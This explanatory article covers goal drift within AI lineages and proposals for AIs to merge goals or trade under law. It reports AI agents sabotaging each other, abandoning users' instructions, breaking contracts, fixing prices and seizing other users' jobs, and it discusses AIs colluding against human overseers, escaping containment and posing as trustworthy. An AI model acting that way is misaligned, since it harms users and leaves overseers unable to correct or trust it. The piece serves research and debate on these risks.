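# Merging goals by negotiation between diverged AI lineages

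## How AI lineages diverge and what it means to merge their goals

Merging goals by negotiation is a proposed way for advanced AI systems to settle a conflict over what they want. Two AIs would agree on a combined goal that counts what each of them cares about, then hand everything they control to a single successor that pursues it. Such a deal is popularly called a value handshake. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly for AIs with separate origins, such as two superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that meet in space. But AIs that disagree may also come from the same lineage, which consists of an AI model and all the models derived from it by copying, fine-tuning or further training. Members of one lineage can end up pursuing different things.

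### How copies of one model come to differ

A developer can run thousands of copies of a trained language model, all identical at first. Developers and customers then fine-tune some copies, which means training them further on a small set of examples, often to specialise them in one line of work. Other copies keep learning on the job by storing notes on past tasks or training on their own results. Both fine-tuning and learning on the job can cause goal drift, a change in what an AI pursues.

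Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, produced a split of this kind on purpose. They prepared two sets of answers to 200 economics questions, one favouring free markets and one leaning left, and fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each. All the answers were in dry academic prose that passed content moderation. They then asked both copies about subjects absent from the training examples, such as criminal justice, the environment and vacation plans, and had another language model score the political lean of each response. On average across topics outside economics, the free-market copy scored 0.19 to the right of the original model on that scale, and the other copy 0.17 to the left. Copies with right-leaning training also tended to turn right at an imaginary fork in the road. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed within one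 percentage point of the original's, so a developer who checked only for competence would not have noticed the change.

This can happen even when nobody intends a political change. Fifty examples of polished workplace advice, like an HR consultancy might write, moved a copy about 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did. The effect was weaker on Google's open model Gemma 3 (0.04 to the right, 0.09 to the left), and it shrank when Graham and colleagues mixed in generic examples. They measured opinions, which are not quite goals. A model can voice a view on criminal justice without being disposed to act on it, and a bargain between AIs would concern what they are disposed to do.

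How far two copies of a model diverge depends heavily on what they are trained on. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model to have compassion for animals, then fine-tuned it for different work. Fine-tuning on general helpfulness pushed its compassion score below that of the untrained base model, while fine-tuning on code left no significant difference from the base. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training on risky financial advice shifted a measure of self-interest by 41 percentage points in a Llama model and by a marginal 6 in a Qwen model, compared with training on prudent advice, which did not shift it. The stage of training also matters. In *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) set a model's stance on subjects such as abortion, and later training on people's preferences between answers barely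 changed it. Further training therefore does not necessarily make two copies diverge.

They can also diverge without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of software tasks and keep a summary of the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the tasks, but only 54.4% when it had the summary to read, although its neural network had not changed. Refusing such requests is more a rule of conduct than a goal, but the result means that two copies with the same network can behave differently because they remember different things. *SEABench* (2026), a test for agents that update themselves, starts from the premise that agents can drift without an attacker, just by pursuing success at a task or adapting to a user's feedback. Drift can also spread from one AI to another. In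 a simulated hedge fund described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents that held to their assigned goal under direct pressure often gave it up after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

But models also inherit a good deal from earlier models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced some odd traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date, largely to the teacher model that had supplied its training examples. Filtering out suspect examples often failed to remove such traits. OpenAI's *Where the Goblins Came From* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and that a fondness for goblins then spread across model generations. Developers also introduce differences deliberately. Each of Anthropic's Claude models reflects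 a slightly different approach to character training, according to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), which compares the values they express in 300,000 conversations. It seems reasonable to expect related models to agree about most things, but not everything.

### Two descendants and their utilities

Suppose that one model has two powerful descendants, one that does drug research and one that runs data centres. Both still care about human health, honest dealing and a stable society, as their common ancestor did. But the drug-research AI now gives extra weight to new medicines, and the data-centre AI gives the same extra weight to computing that never fails. If a large stock of laboratories, chips and power stations became available, each AI would use it differently.

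A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The Alignment Forum's *utility function* explains that these numbers measure how strongly the agent pursues one thing relative to others. Doubling all of them therefore doesn't change the agent's choices. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

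The table gives invented utilities for the two AIs. Its last two columns add them up under two different sets of weights.

| Outcome | Drug-research AI | Data-centre AI | Weighted sum, 50–50 | Weighted sum, 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight (expected utility) | 56 | 44 | 50 | 53.6 |
| Drug-research AI takes everything | 100 | 40 | 70 | 88 |
| Data-centre AI takes everything | 40 | 100 | 70 | 52 |
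| Each takes half of everything | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One joint plan for all the resources | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

An AI that gets nothing still scores 40, because the other one will spend part of the resources on goals they share. The figures for fighting assume that the drug-research AI has a 60% chance of winning and that the destruction costs each side 20 points whoever wins. Its expected utility is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, and the data-centre AI's is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44. If the AIs would fight when talks fail, these two numbers are the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. Neither AI has reason to accept less, so both outcomes in which one side takes everything are ruled out, since the loser would do better to fight.

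An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make it better for one party without making it worse for another. Splitting everything in half is not Pareto-optimal, because the joint plan is better for both AIs. The joint plan and the two lopsided outcomes are all Pareto-optimal, so an outcome can be Pareto-optimal without being fair.

A weighted sum multiplies each party's utility by a number representing how much that party counts, then adds the results. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, write it as w¹U¹ + w²U², where the U's are the utility functions and the w's are the weights. They cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that if the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises such a sum for some fixed weights. This is why proposals for merging usually take a weighted sum as the combined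 goal. However, the theorem requires shared beliefs, which AIs with different experience may not have.

The choice of weights can determine which outcome has the highest sum. At 50–50 and 60–40, the joint plan has the highest sum in the table. Once the drug-research AI's weight passes 70%, the outcome in which it takes everything has the highest sum, and the data-centre AI would rather fight than sign. The weights also mean nothing until both sides have fixed their scales, because doubling the data-centre AI's numbers would change the sums without changing any of its own choices.

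### Fight, divide, trade, sign a treaty or merge

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) defines bargaining broadly as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. The two AIs can resolve their dispute in several ways, and the differences between these methods matter for what follows.

AIs with different goals could fight. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, excerpted on the forum LessWrong, imagines one superintelligence that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that prefers thumbtacks. In a war, each would risk total defeat and divert resources to weapons. The winner might be left too weak to face a third party, or the loser might destroy what it could not keep. Alexander adds that fighting would also be unnecessary if both could predict the winner.

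The two AIs could divide the resources and operate separately. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* describes a split in proportion to military strength or chance of victory. It calls both this and merging a value handshake, though Alexander's own example is a merger. In the table, an even division is worth 70 to each side. This is less than 82 because one AI mainly wants laboratories and the other mainly wants power stations, but each gets only half of the kind it prefers.

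Trade can close that gap. If the data-centre AI exchanged its laboratories for the drug-research AI's power stations, and trade were perfect, they would arrive at the joint plan while keeping their own goals. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) lists the losses in actual trade, which come from bargaining, enforcing contracts, and deals that never happen because one side lacks information that the other has.

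In a treaty, the AIs make promises about their future conduct, such as leaving each other's sites alone or not building weapons. A treaty can protect a division or set the rules for trade, and it holds as long as both AIs keep their promises or something forces them to.

Dai describes merging as creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions, then transferring all information and physical assets to it. Alternatively, each AI could rewrite itself to pursue the combined function. In Alexander's example, two superintelligences with 60–40 odds in a war adopt a successor that pursues a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Weighting the goals 60–40 need not split the goods 60–40. In the running example, those weights pick the joint plan, which the two sides value equally. Merging goals also differs from averaging the internal parameters of two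 neural networks, which engineers already do.

After a division, a trade or a treaty, there are still two agents with two goals, and either may later gain by cheating. A merger removes this incentive because no separate parties remain. The successor can also move a laboratory from one use to another without a contract, and an outside rival faces a single opponent. Trading partners must monitor each other for as long as they deal, but according to Dai, merging AIs need to verify only once, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed function. However, a merger is hard to undo, because an AI that accepted poor weights or misjudged what the successor would do no longer exists as a party that could renegotiate.

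### What the subject rests on

No AI systems are known to have negotiated a merger of their goals. Discussion of the subject relies on argument, theory from economics and decision-making, and indirect evidence from systems that do something simpler. One example is the training method in *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), where two language-model agents with opposed values talk until a judge model finds that they have explicitly agreed on one plan for a user's problem. Neither agent adopts any of the other's values in the process.

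Experiments with contracts are less encouraging. The language-model agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did, and they broke the contracts when it was convenient. Instructions against cheating made them cheat less, but often at a substantial loss of value. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal, and two diverged AIs might well be in unequal positions. These results are evidence against the claim that current models already bargain well. They are weaker evidence about the AIs the proposal concerns, which would be far more capable and might be able to inspect each other or bind themselves in ways that today's agents cannot. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes it as an open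 research question how AIs could make commitments based on their values, with some guarantee of sincerity.

With so little to observe, writers disagree about where bargaining among such AIs would lead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), sorts AI futures into "monotheism", with one dominant AI, and "polytheism", with many that compete. Views on merging divide in roughly the same way, with one position in between:

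- **Merge into one agent.** Dai argues that AIs will probably combine their utility functions, because a single agent avoids the lasting costs of dealing with others.
- **Stay separate and trade.** The economist Robin Hanson, whose argument Dai disputes in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), puts the emphasis on shared law and property rights, under which agents with different values can live side by side.
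- **Form a coalition.** On the view in between, AIs could act together as a coalitional agent, whose parts keep their own goals and decide by an agreed procedure.

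## The case for merging

Two companies that could both gain by working together can sign contracts or merge. Dai's 2008 post "trade or merge?" opens with this choice and compares the overheads of the two options. A merger saves some of the ongoing costs of contracts but raises agency costs, the losses that occur when people who act on someone else's behalf have interests of their own. After the merger, both workforces answer to one board, but each manager may still want a bigger budget or less work. The owners pay for supervision and audits, and they also bear the losses that these fail to prevent.

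Dai claimed that AIs could merge without these lasting agency costs. The successor would have the agreed function as its own goal, so nobody would have to keep monitoring it. The original AIs would need to check it only while they built it. Dai expected this to be much easier than establishing what program an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show a doctored copy of its program, whereas two AIs that build a third one together can watch each part go in. Dai later called this secure joint construction.

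If merging takes fewer resources than trading for two AIs, the same may be true for the merged AI and the next one it meets. Dai concluded that perhaps "any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton", meaning a single agent without rivals.

The scheme requires each AI to give up its separate existence. An AI that only wants there to be many paperclips loses nothing by this if a successor makes them instead. Few people would agree to such terms, because they also want to enjoy things themselves, have status and stay alive. When a reader compared the scheme to raising children, Dai replied that people generally hand over their resources to their children as late as possible, whereas these AIs would do it as soon as possible. Utility theory doesn't rule out an AI that comes to value its own survival, and such an AI would behave more like the parents.

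Dai extended the argument to minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. Each member of a group could adopt the same combined function, provided that a trusted third party confirmed that they all had. The last two groups would have no third party to do this. Dai also doubted that every intelligence should be treated as a maximiser of something, because some goals, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, may not fit that description. Dai suggested that an AI might satisfy those goals first, after which its remaining goals would fit. Dai later gave counterexamples to a simple merger.

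The claim that one check is enough seems more doubtful, because it holds only if the successor's goal then stays fixed. If the successor were a neural network that copied itself and kept learning, its copies could diverge just as copies of today's models do. The successor would then have to supervise them, which would bring back the agency costs.

### War, treaties and the 60–40 successor

Ten years later the idea appeared under its popular name, "values handshakes", on Slate Star Codex, then a widely read blog. Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, called them "a proposed form of trade between superintelligences" and did not claim to have invented them. The essay came out on 1 April and is openly half-joking. It ends with all the superintelligences in all possible universes merging into something like God, but the passage on handshakes makes sense without that ending.

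Alexander argues that war between the AIs would be dangerous and wasteful, and redundant if both could predict the winner. In the essay's example, a desperate loser might trigger vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy the universe.

A peace treaty would also avoid a war, so a merger has the advantage only if treaties are hard to enforce. An example from the discussion of Dai's 2019 post on coordination shows why they might be. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. The two could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with B staying independent on one of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll and nothing enforces the agreement, A can attack anyway. B's overall chance of being conquered would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, worse than if it had gone to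 war at the start. Paying B to surrender also fails, because A could take the payment back after moving in. A completed merger leaves no separate party to break its word, although one side might still cheat during the handover.

Alexander's 60–40 merger assumes that the two AIs already trust each other and agree on the odds. Alexander sees two advantages over a treaty that divides the universe: the merged AI can put every resource to its best use without trading, and it is completely unified against outside threats. Allies can also unite against a threat, but an enemy may be able to persuade one of them to switch sides by offering it a deal.

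### What merging gains over dividing

To see how much the first advantage is worth, suppose the two AIs have 100 units of steel wire and 100 units of brass sheet. A unit of wire makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a unit of sheet makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks.

If the AIs divide both materials equally and do not trade, the paperclip AI makes 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 paperclips, and the thumbtack AI makes 150 thumbtacks in the same way. A merged successor could turn all the wire into paperclips and all the sheet into thumbtacks, making 200 of each, a third more than the separate AIs make.

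However, the AIs could reach the same result by trading. Each time the paperclip AI swaps a unit of sheet for a unit of wire, it gives up material for 1 paperclip and receives material for 2. The thumbtack AI gains 1 thumbtack from the same swap. After 50 swaps, each AI holds 100 units of the material it uses best and can make 200 products.

Unequal shares do not change this, as the table shows. In its last three rows the paperclip AI is the stronger party.

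| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, no trade | 150 | 150 |
| Equal division, then 50 free swaps | 200 | 200 |
| Equal division, then 50 swaps that each cost both sides 0.2 products | 190 | 190 |
| Merged successor aiming at an even mix | 200 | 200 |
| 60–40 division of both materials, no trade | 180 | 120 |
| 60–40 division, then a trade of 40 wire for 35 sheet | 225 | 150 |
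| Merged successor aiming at a 60–40 mix | 225 | 150 |

The 60–40 mix in the last row is a ratio of goods, as in Alexander's essay. A successor that maximised a sum weighted at 0.6 per paperclip and 0.4 per thumbtack would make 200 of each. It would still make thumbtacks from all the sheet, because a unit of sheet would be worth 0.8 to it as two thumbtacks and 0.6 as a paperclip.

Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whoever owns what at the start. Merging therefore has no advantage in production over frictionless trade, so the case for it has to rest on the costs of real trade and the difficulty of enforcing deals.

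Those losses could add up over time. Suppose the same amounts of wire and sheet arrive every year and each AI loses 0.2 products per swap, or 10 products a year. If building and checking a successor used up 60 products from each AI once, the merger would make up for that in six years. If each AI lost 1 product or more per swap, trade would not be worthwhile, and the two AIs would stay at 150 products each unless they merged. AIs that expect to exist for millions of years might give up a great many products to merge if doing so ended even small annual losses.

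But AIs that can merge may also be unusually good at trading. If they can inspect a successor well enough to trust it with everything they own, they can probably also write and monitor contracts using few resources. If each swap used up 0.01 products, the same merger would take 120 years to break even, and in the meantime each AI would have lost the option of changing its mind. Dai's argument therefore requires trade to stay costly relative to merging, even among agents that are far better than humans at both.

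### Whether competition would favour AIs that merge

In 2019 Dai gave a more general argument that does not depend on utility functions or on any particular way of merging. It was a reply to Hanson, who had found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. Dai argued that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will eventually be able to explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution could, and that some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than humans do. Because coordination is a significant competitive advantage, designers will aim for it or evolution will select for it. Dai accepted that designers might have to sacrifice some of this ability for something else they valued, but saw no specific reason to expect that, and thought it would become less likely as they explored more kinds of mind.

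Dai described one source of this advantage in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a follow-up from June 2019. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Large companies have several advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. If all the workers were AGIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, nearly all the costs of conflicting values would disappear. For example, the company would not have to monitor its staff for shirking, and it would not lose good deals because one department hid information from another. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not control an entire economy. A country that organized its economy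 this way might outcompete those that refused.

Identical copies of one model would start with this advantage but gradually lose it as their goals drifted apart. Merging is one way for a diverged lineage to regain it. A developer that still controlled the copies could also retrain them or replace them with fresh ones, without any negotiation. Dai's point about scale therefore supports shared goals more than it supports reaching them by bargaining. Bargaining becomes relevant when no one can impose a common goal on all the copies.

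One reader objected to the argument from competition, saying that if cooperation always gave an advantage, organisms would never fight over resources. They do fight, the reader argued, because an organism that can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without giving anything up will do so. Dai answered that the argument concerned cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual. A merger would meet that condition if an AI gained influence over the successor only by handing over what it owned. This would prevent free riding by AIs that join the merger, but an AI that stays outside could still benefit from the peace between its neighbours while keeping its own goal and resources, and competition might reward that too.

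Another reader argued that superintelligent AIs would be as superhuman at cheating as at cooperating. The reply was that they would probably be much better than people at cheating people, but not necessarily at cheating each other, since they would also be better at detecting and preventing it. That seems reasonable, but it is no particular reason to expect detection to stay ahead of cheating.

As long as people decide which AIs to run, they may well prefer AIs that make no private deals with a competitor's AI. Dai's 2019 post on coordination pointed to a similar conflict between merging and corrigibility. Some safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If the ability to merge matters for competitiveness, corrigible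 AIs will be at a disadvantage, and the safest designs may lose out.

Dai still regards strong coordination among AIs as a danger. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's November 2025 list of AI risk problems that Dai has tried to make clearer, includes the risk that high coordination ability leads to greater economies of scale and a concentration of resources and power. That entry is about coordination in general rather than merging in particular.

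### Merging or only collusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version of the view. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement answering readers' questions, addresses the hope that AIs will need property rights among themselves and will therefore respect human property too.

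Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there may never be a society of AIs that needs such rights. One AI might get far enough ahead to control the whole world. Several AIs might instead build a single successor with their combined goals, or fuse their minds directly to avoid wasteful competition. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "a hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge. By their definition, copies of an AI that all work toward the same end are pieces of one AI, so a lineage would become several AIs once its members seriously competed with each other.

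They then consider a future in which distinct AIs do set up property rights, and argue that the arrangement would exclude humans. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI. Humans could not join such a deal because they could not tell an honest design for the third AI from one that would cheat them.

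The supplement is more definite about collusion. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* discusses proposals to keep AIs in check by having them report on one another, and argues that AIs smart enough to matter would "likely collude". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the proposals to a city of feuding sociopaths governed by a few children, who pay informers out of a treasure chest. The payments work until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. If humans were about to build a superintelligence that shared human goals, the other AIs would be losing their last chance at the universe's resources, so they would search especially hard for ways to seize resources and split them among themselves.

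Collusion requires much less than a merger. The AIs would need a common opponent and some agreement on how to split the spoils, but each could keep its own goal and they could become rivals again afterwards. European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, and thirty years later they were at war with each other. Splitting the spoils is also a way of dividing resources, which Alexander thought a merger would improve on. The supplement therefore predicts that AIs would make deals with each other at humanity's expense, and treats a merged goal as only one form such a deal might take.

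## The case for separate AIs that trade under law

Deals among AIs look less threatening if they are made under property and contract law that also covers humans. On this view, the drug-research AI and the data-centre AI from the running example would stay separate and trade. Many other AIs would back the courts, so neither could take what it wanted by force.

Separate AIs trading under a common law can keep drifting apart as long as they obey it, whereas a merged successor has to keep the agreed goal permanently. In this respect, trade suits a diverging lineage better than a merger does, though the losses from trade never end.

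### Hanson's retirees

Hanson made this case in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. Most students in Hanson's law and economics class had said they wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and low in status. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the larger point.

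Hanson argues that people forced to emigrate would choose a country where they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence. They would not choose one because its inhabitants were short and sickly, or because of how the inhabitants answered a survey about values. By the same reasoning, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best ones to live with are capable and law-abiding, since they make productive partners. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, people need not care much what that is. Hanson allows for minor exceptions, such as disliking neighbours who crowd the same hiking trails.

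Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people would be like retirees choosing a country, with few skills to sell and living on what they owned. Hanson hopes that robots will "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. A robot that robbed a human would then break a law that also protected its own property, and people's savings could buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

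One commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that such laws must include ways to prevent centralised power. Another pointed out that engineers who can make robots value obedience to the law can presumably give them other values too. On that second point, Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* responds to an ideal described by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which people could prove that AIs, and every system those AIs went on to build, would always have certain benign values. Hanson thinks this would require very strict controls. He thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to sign contracts that pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, and such contracts have many historical precedents.

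Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a legal version of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They use game theory to argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and an attacker would lose all future ones. This should work best in Hanson's early period, when people still have something to sell.

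### Whether coordination grows by degrees

Such laws would matter little if AIs were soon able to act as a single agent. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that this is unlikely to happen suddenly, because the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Today's AIs cannot merge, and he expects their ability to coordinate to increase gradually, with some AIs ahead of others. People would notice power concentrating and could pull back before the harm became extreme.

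Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so a flawless coalition of AIs would not arise while humans were still in charge. Until then, law and compromise should work fairly well even among agents of unequal power, since a strong agent routinely loses less by obeying the law than by going to war. Some agents may coordinate better among themselves than with everyone else, but Barnett doesn't think this would necessarily bring down the legal system.

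One reader replied that gradual progress could still end with advanced AIs acting as one agent, and that the failings of current AIs are weak evidence about later ones. Barnett answered that a gradual concentration of power would at least be predictable, which would make the problem dramatically easier.

That is true only if people can see the change and reverse it. AIs that were getting better at coordinating might also get better at hiding it, and companies that relied on them might not want to pull back. The point about timing is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if a flawless coalition formed after the handover, the people alive then would still depend on it to respect their property.

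### Competition and merged minds

Millidge's December 2025 keynote gives reasons to expect both lasting variety and eventual merger. Millidge doubts that fierce competition among many AIs would strip away every value except the drive for power and resources, because fierce competition in nature has produced great diversity. Plankton all live on sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. Competition also produces cooperation, since a group that works together can beat individuals who don't. Millidge thinks kindness, anger at cheats and political liberalism all developed because they help such groups hold together.

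This kind of cooperation needs agents of roughly equal power who gain from trade and remember who cheated them. AIs might not meet these conditions. Two humans with many interests can usually find something to trade, but an AI that cares only about paperclips has much less to offer one that cares only about staplers.

AIs might also stop being separate agents. Millidge thinks that coordination costs limit empires, much as Dai thinks they limit companies, and that AIs able to send out exact copies of themselves would escape this limit. Many minds might then combine into a super-mind, as single cells once combined into animals. If joining were better for each mind than staying out, they could all end up as one agent, as Dai also suggested. Millidge sees no way to reverse this. Minds might instead come together for a while and then disperse, as the cells of a slime mould do.

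Distance would limit how large a super-mind could grow. A mind surrounding a star might need minutes for each thought, because signals cannot cross it faster than light. A colony at another star would mostly act alone and could drift from its parent's goals. Even within a super-mind, some parts might start reproducing for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer.

Millidge is cautiously hopeful about what a super-mind would value, because it would have to attract the minds that joined it. If most of those minds shared some values with humans, the super-mind's values might be decent by human standards. Millidge also suggests connecting people to the AIs through brain-computer interfaces, but calls these thoughts preliminary and reports having no good answers.

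### How well present AIs coordinate

Several 2026 experiments put AI agents in situations that resemble parts of this debate. One, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), comes close to a conflict within a lineage. Anthropic set three copies of one Claude model to work on the same software, each told to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

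Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many successful truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in, relying on an outside authority much as people rely on a court. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the software ran best, and the losers gave up the code.

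The copies, which had opposed goals, settled that contest by negotiation, but they did not merge their goals. One goal won outright, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in the language Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater skill had also made them quicker to use force.

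Agents with no conflict of goals can still coordinate badly. Hanson made this point in an exchange with Dai, who thinks most coordination costs come from differences in values. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

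With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Much of the sepsis gap came from agents in teams keeping to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program or fix dangers they found. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help, but a designated safety lead together with a written safety specification did. Merging goals could not have prevented this failure, because the agents were already working towards the same goals.

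In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents with separate goals in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one coordinator acting for all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives Claude Opus 5's average results, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome, when team members could message each other.

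| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with extra rules or a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

A single agent serving everyone did better than separate agents, as Dai would expect, but simple institutions closed the gap. At the clinic, the most important addition was a standing rule against sending urgent patients away with an alternative to a same-day visit. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they all knew the release manager's order of priority. Both results favour Hanson's side, but the researchers supplied the rules. AIs living under their own law would have to devise rules and get each other to accept them.

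Respect for other users' property varied by model. In the computing-budget scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually had higher total scores, which is some evidence against the view that property rights make everyone richer. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

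Agents can also be too alike to share resources well. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier of two roads. None of them averaged under 60 minutes, whereas 129 of the 240 human participants did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left part of a shared service unused. They wasted less when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Some divergence within a lineage might therefore help its members share resources by making them less likely to make the same choice at the same time.

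These results are hard to extrapolate to much more capable systems. Anthropic also tested whether groups of four agents could pool facts that each held privately. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached the right decision about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Together with the truces, this suggests that some of the present failures may soon disappear. The sepsis results suggest that others may not, or at least that general ability does not automatically remove them. Like the earlier experiments with contracts, these experiments did not let agents verify each other's goals or build a joint successor. The results are better evidence against the weaker assumption that AIs will work together smoothly because they are clever or come from the same model.

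AI agents easily coordinated on prices in one of Anthropic's tests. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

### Whether the law would cover humans

The sellers in that test avoided conflict with each other in a way that would have cost buyers money. The main objection to Hanson's proposal is that law among AIs could similarly prevent conflict between the AIs at humans' expense.

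In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai quotes Hanson's passage about retirement and rejects its condition. Dai argues that AIs that could merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, much less the same laws they used with humans. If so, working to preserve human legal institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile. Dai adds that even if many humans did survive in retirement, most of the universe's potential would probably still be wasted. Some readers doubted that AIs would have utility functions explicit enough to merge, but Dai's objection does not depend on merging.

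A commenter on Dai's post illustrated this by imagining a Native American prophet who tells the tribe that the laws European nations use among themselves will protect it too, provided it registers as a nation and signs treaties. The prophet would have been disastrously wrong. European powers made deals like the one at the Berlin Conference despite their rivalries, and often cut out their own local allies. They had separate goals and laws among themselves, but those laws didn't extend to the people whose land they were taking.

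In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) examines three conquistadors with AI in mind and warns that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI. History can only suggest what AIs might do, but these cases refute the general claim that parties who need law among themselves will extend it to everyone else.

Soares has argued that humans would also have little to bargain with. Suppose that people have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips, and they offer to release it in return for half the universe. Soares thinks it would hack its way out, but sets that aside. Once free, the AI would keep its promise only if doing so led to more paperclips. That requires the people's decision to depend on what the AI will really do later, so they must understand its mind in depth. If they release it after a rough look that suggests an even chance of honesty,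 they would release a cheat just as readily as an honest AI, and the cheat would end up with twice as many paperclips. The AI has a reason to make itself easy to understand, but a stronger reason to only appear so. Soares adds that people able to tell the difference could probably build an AI with good goals instead, and would not need the bargain.

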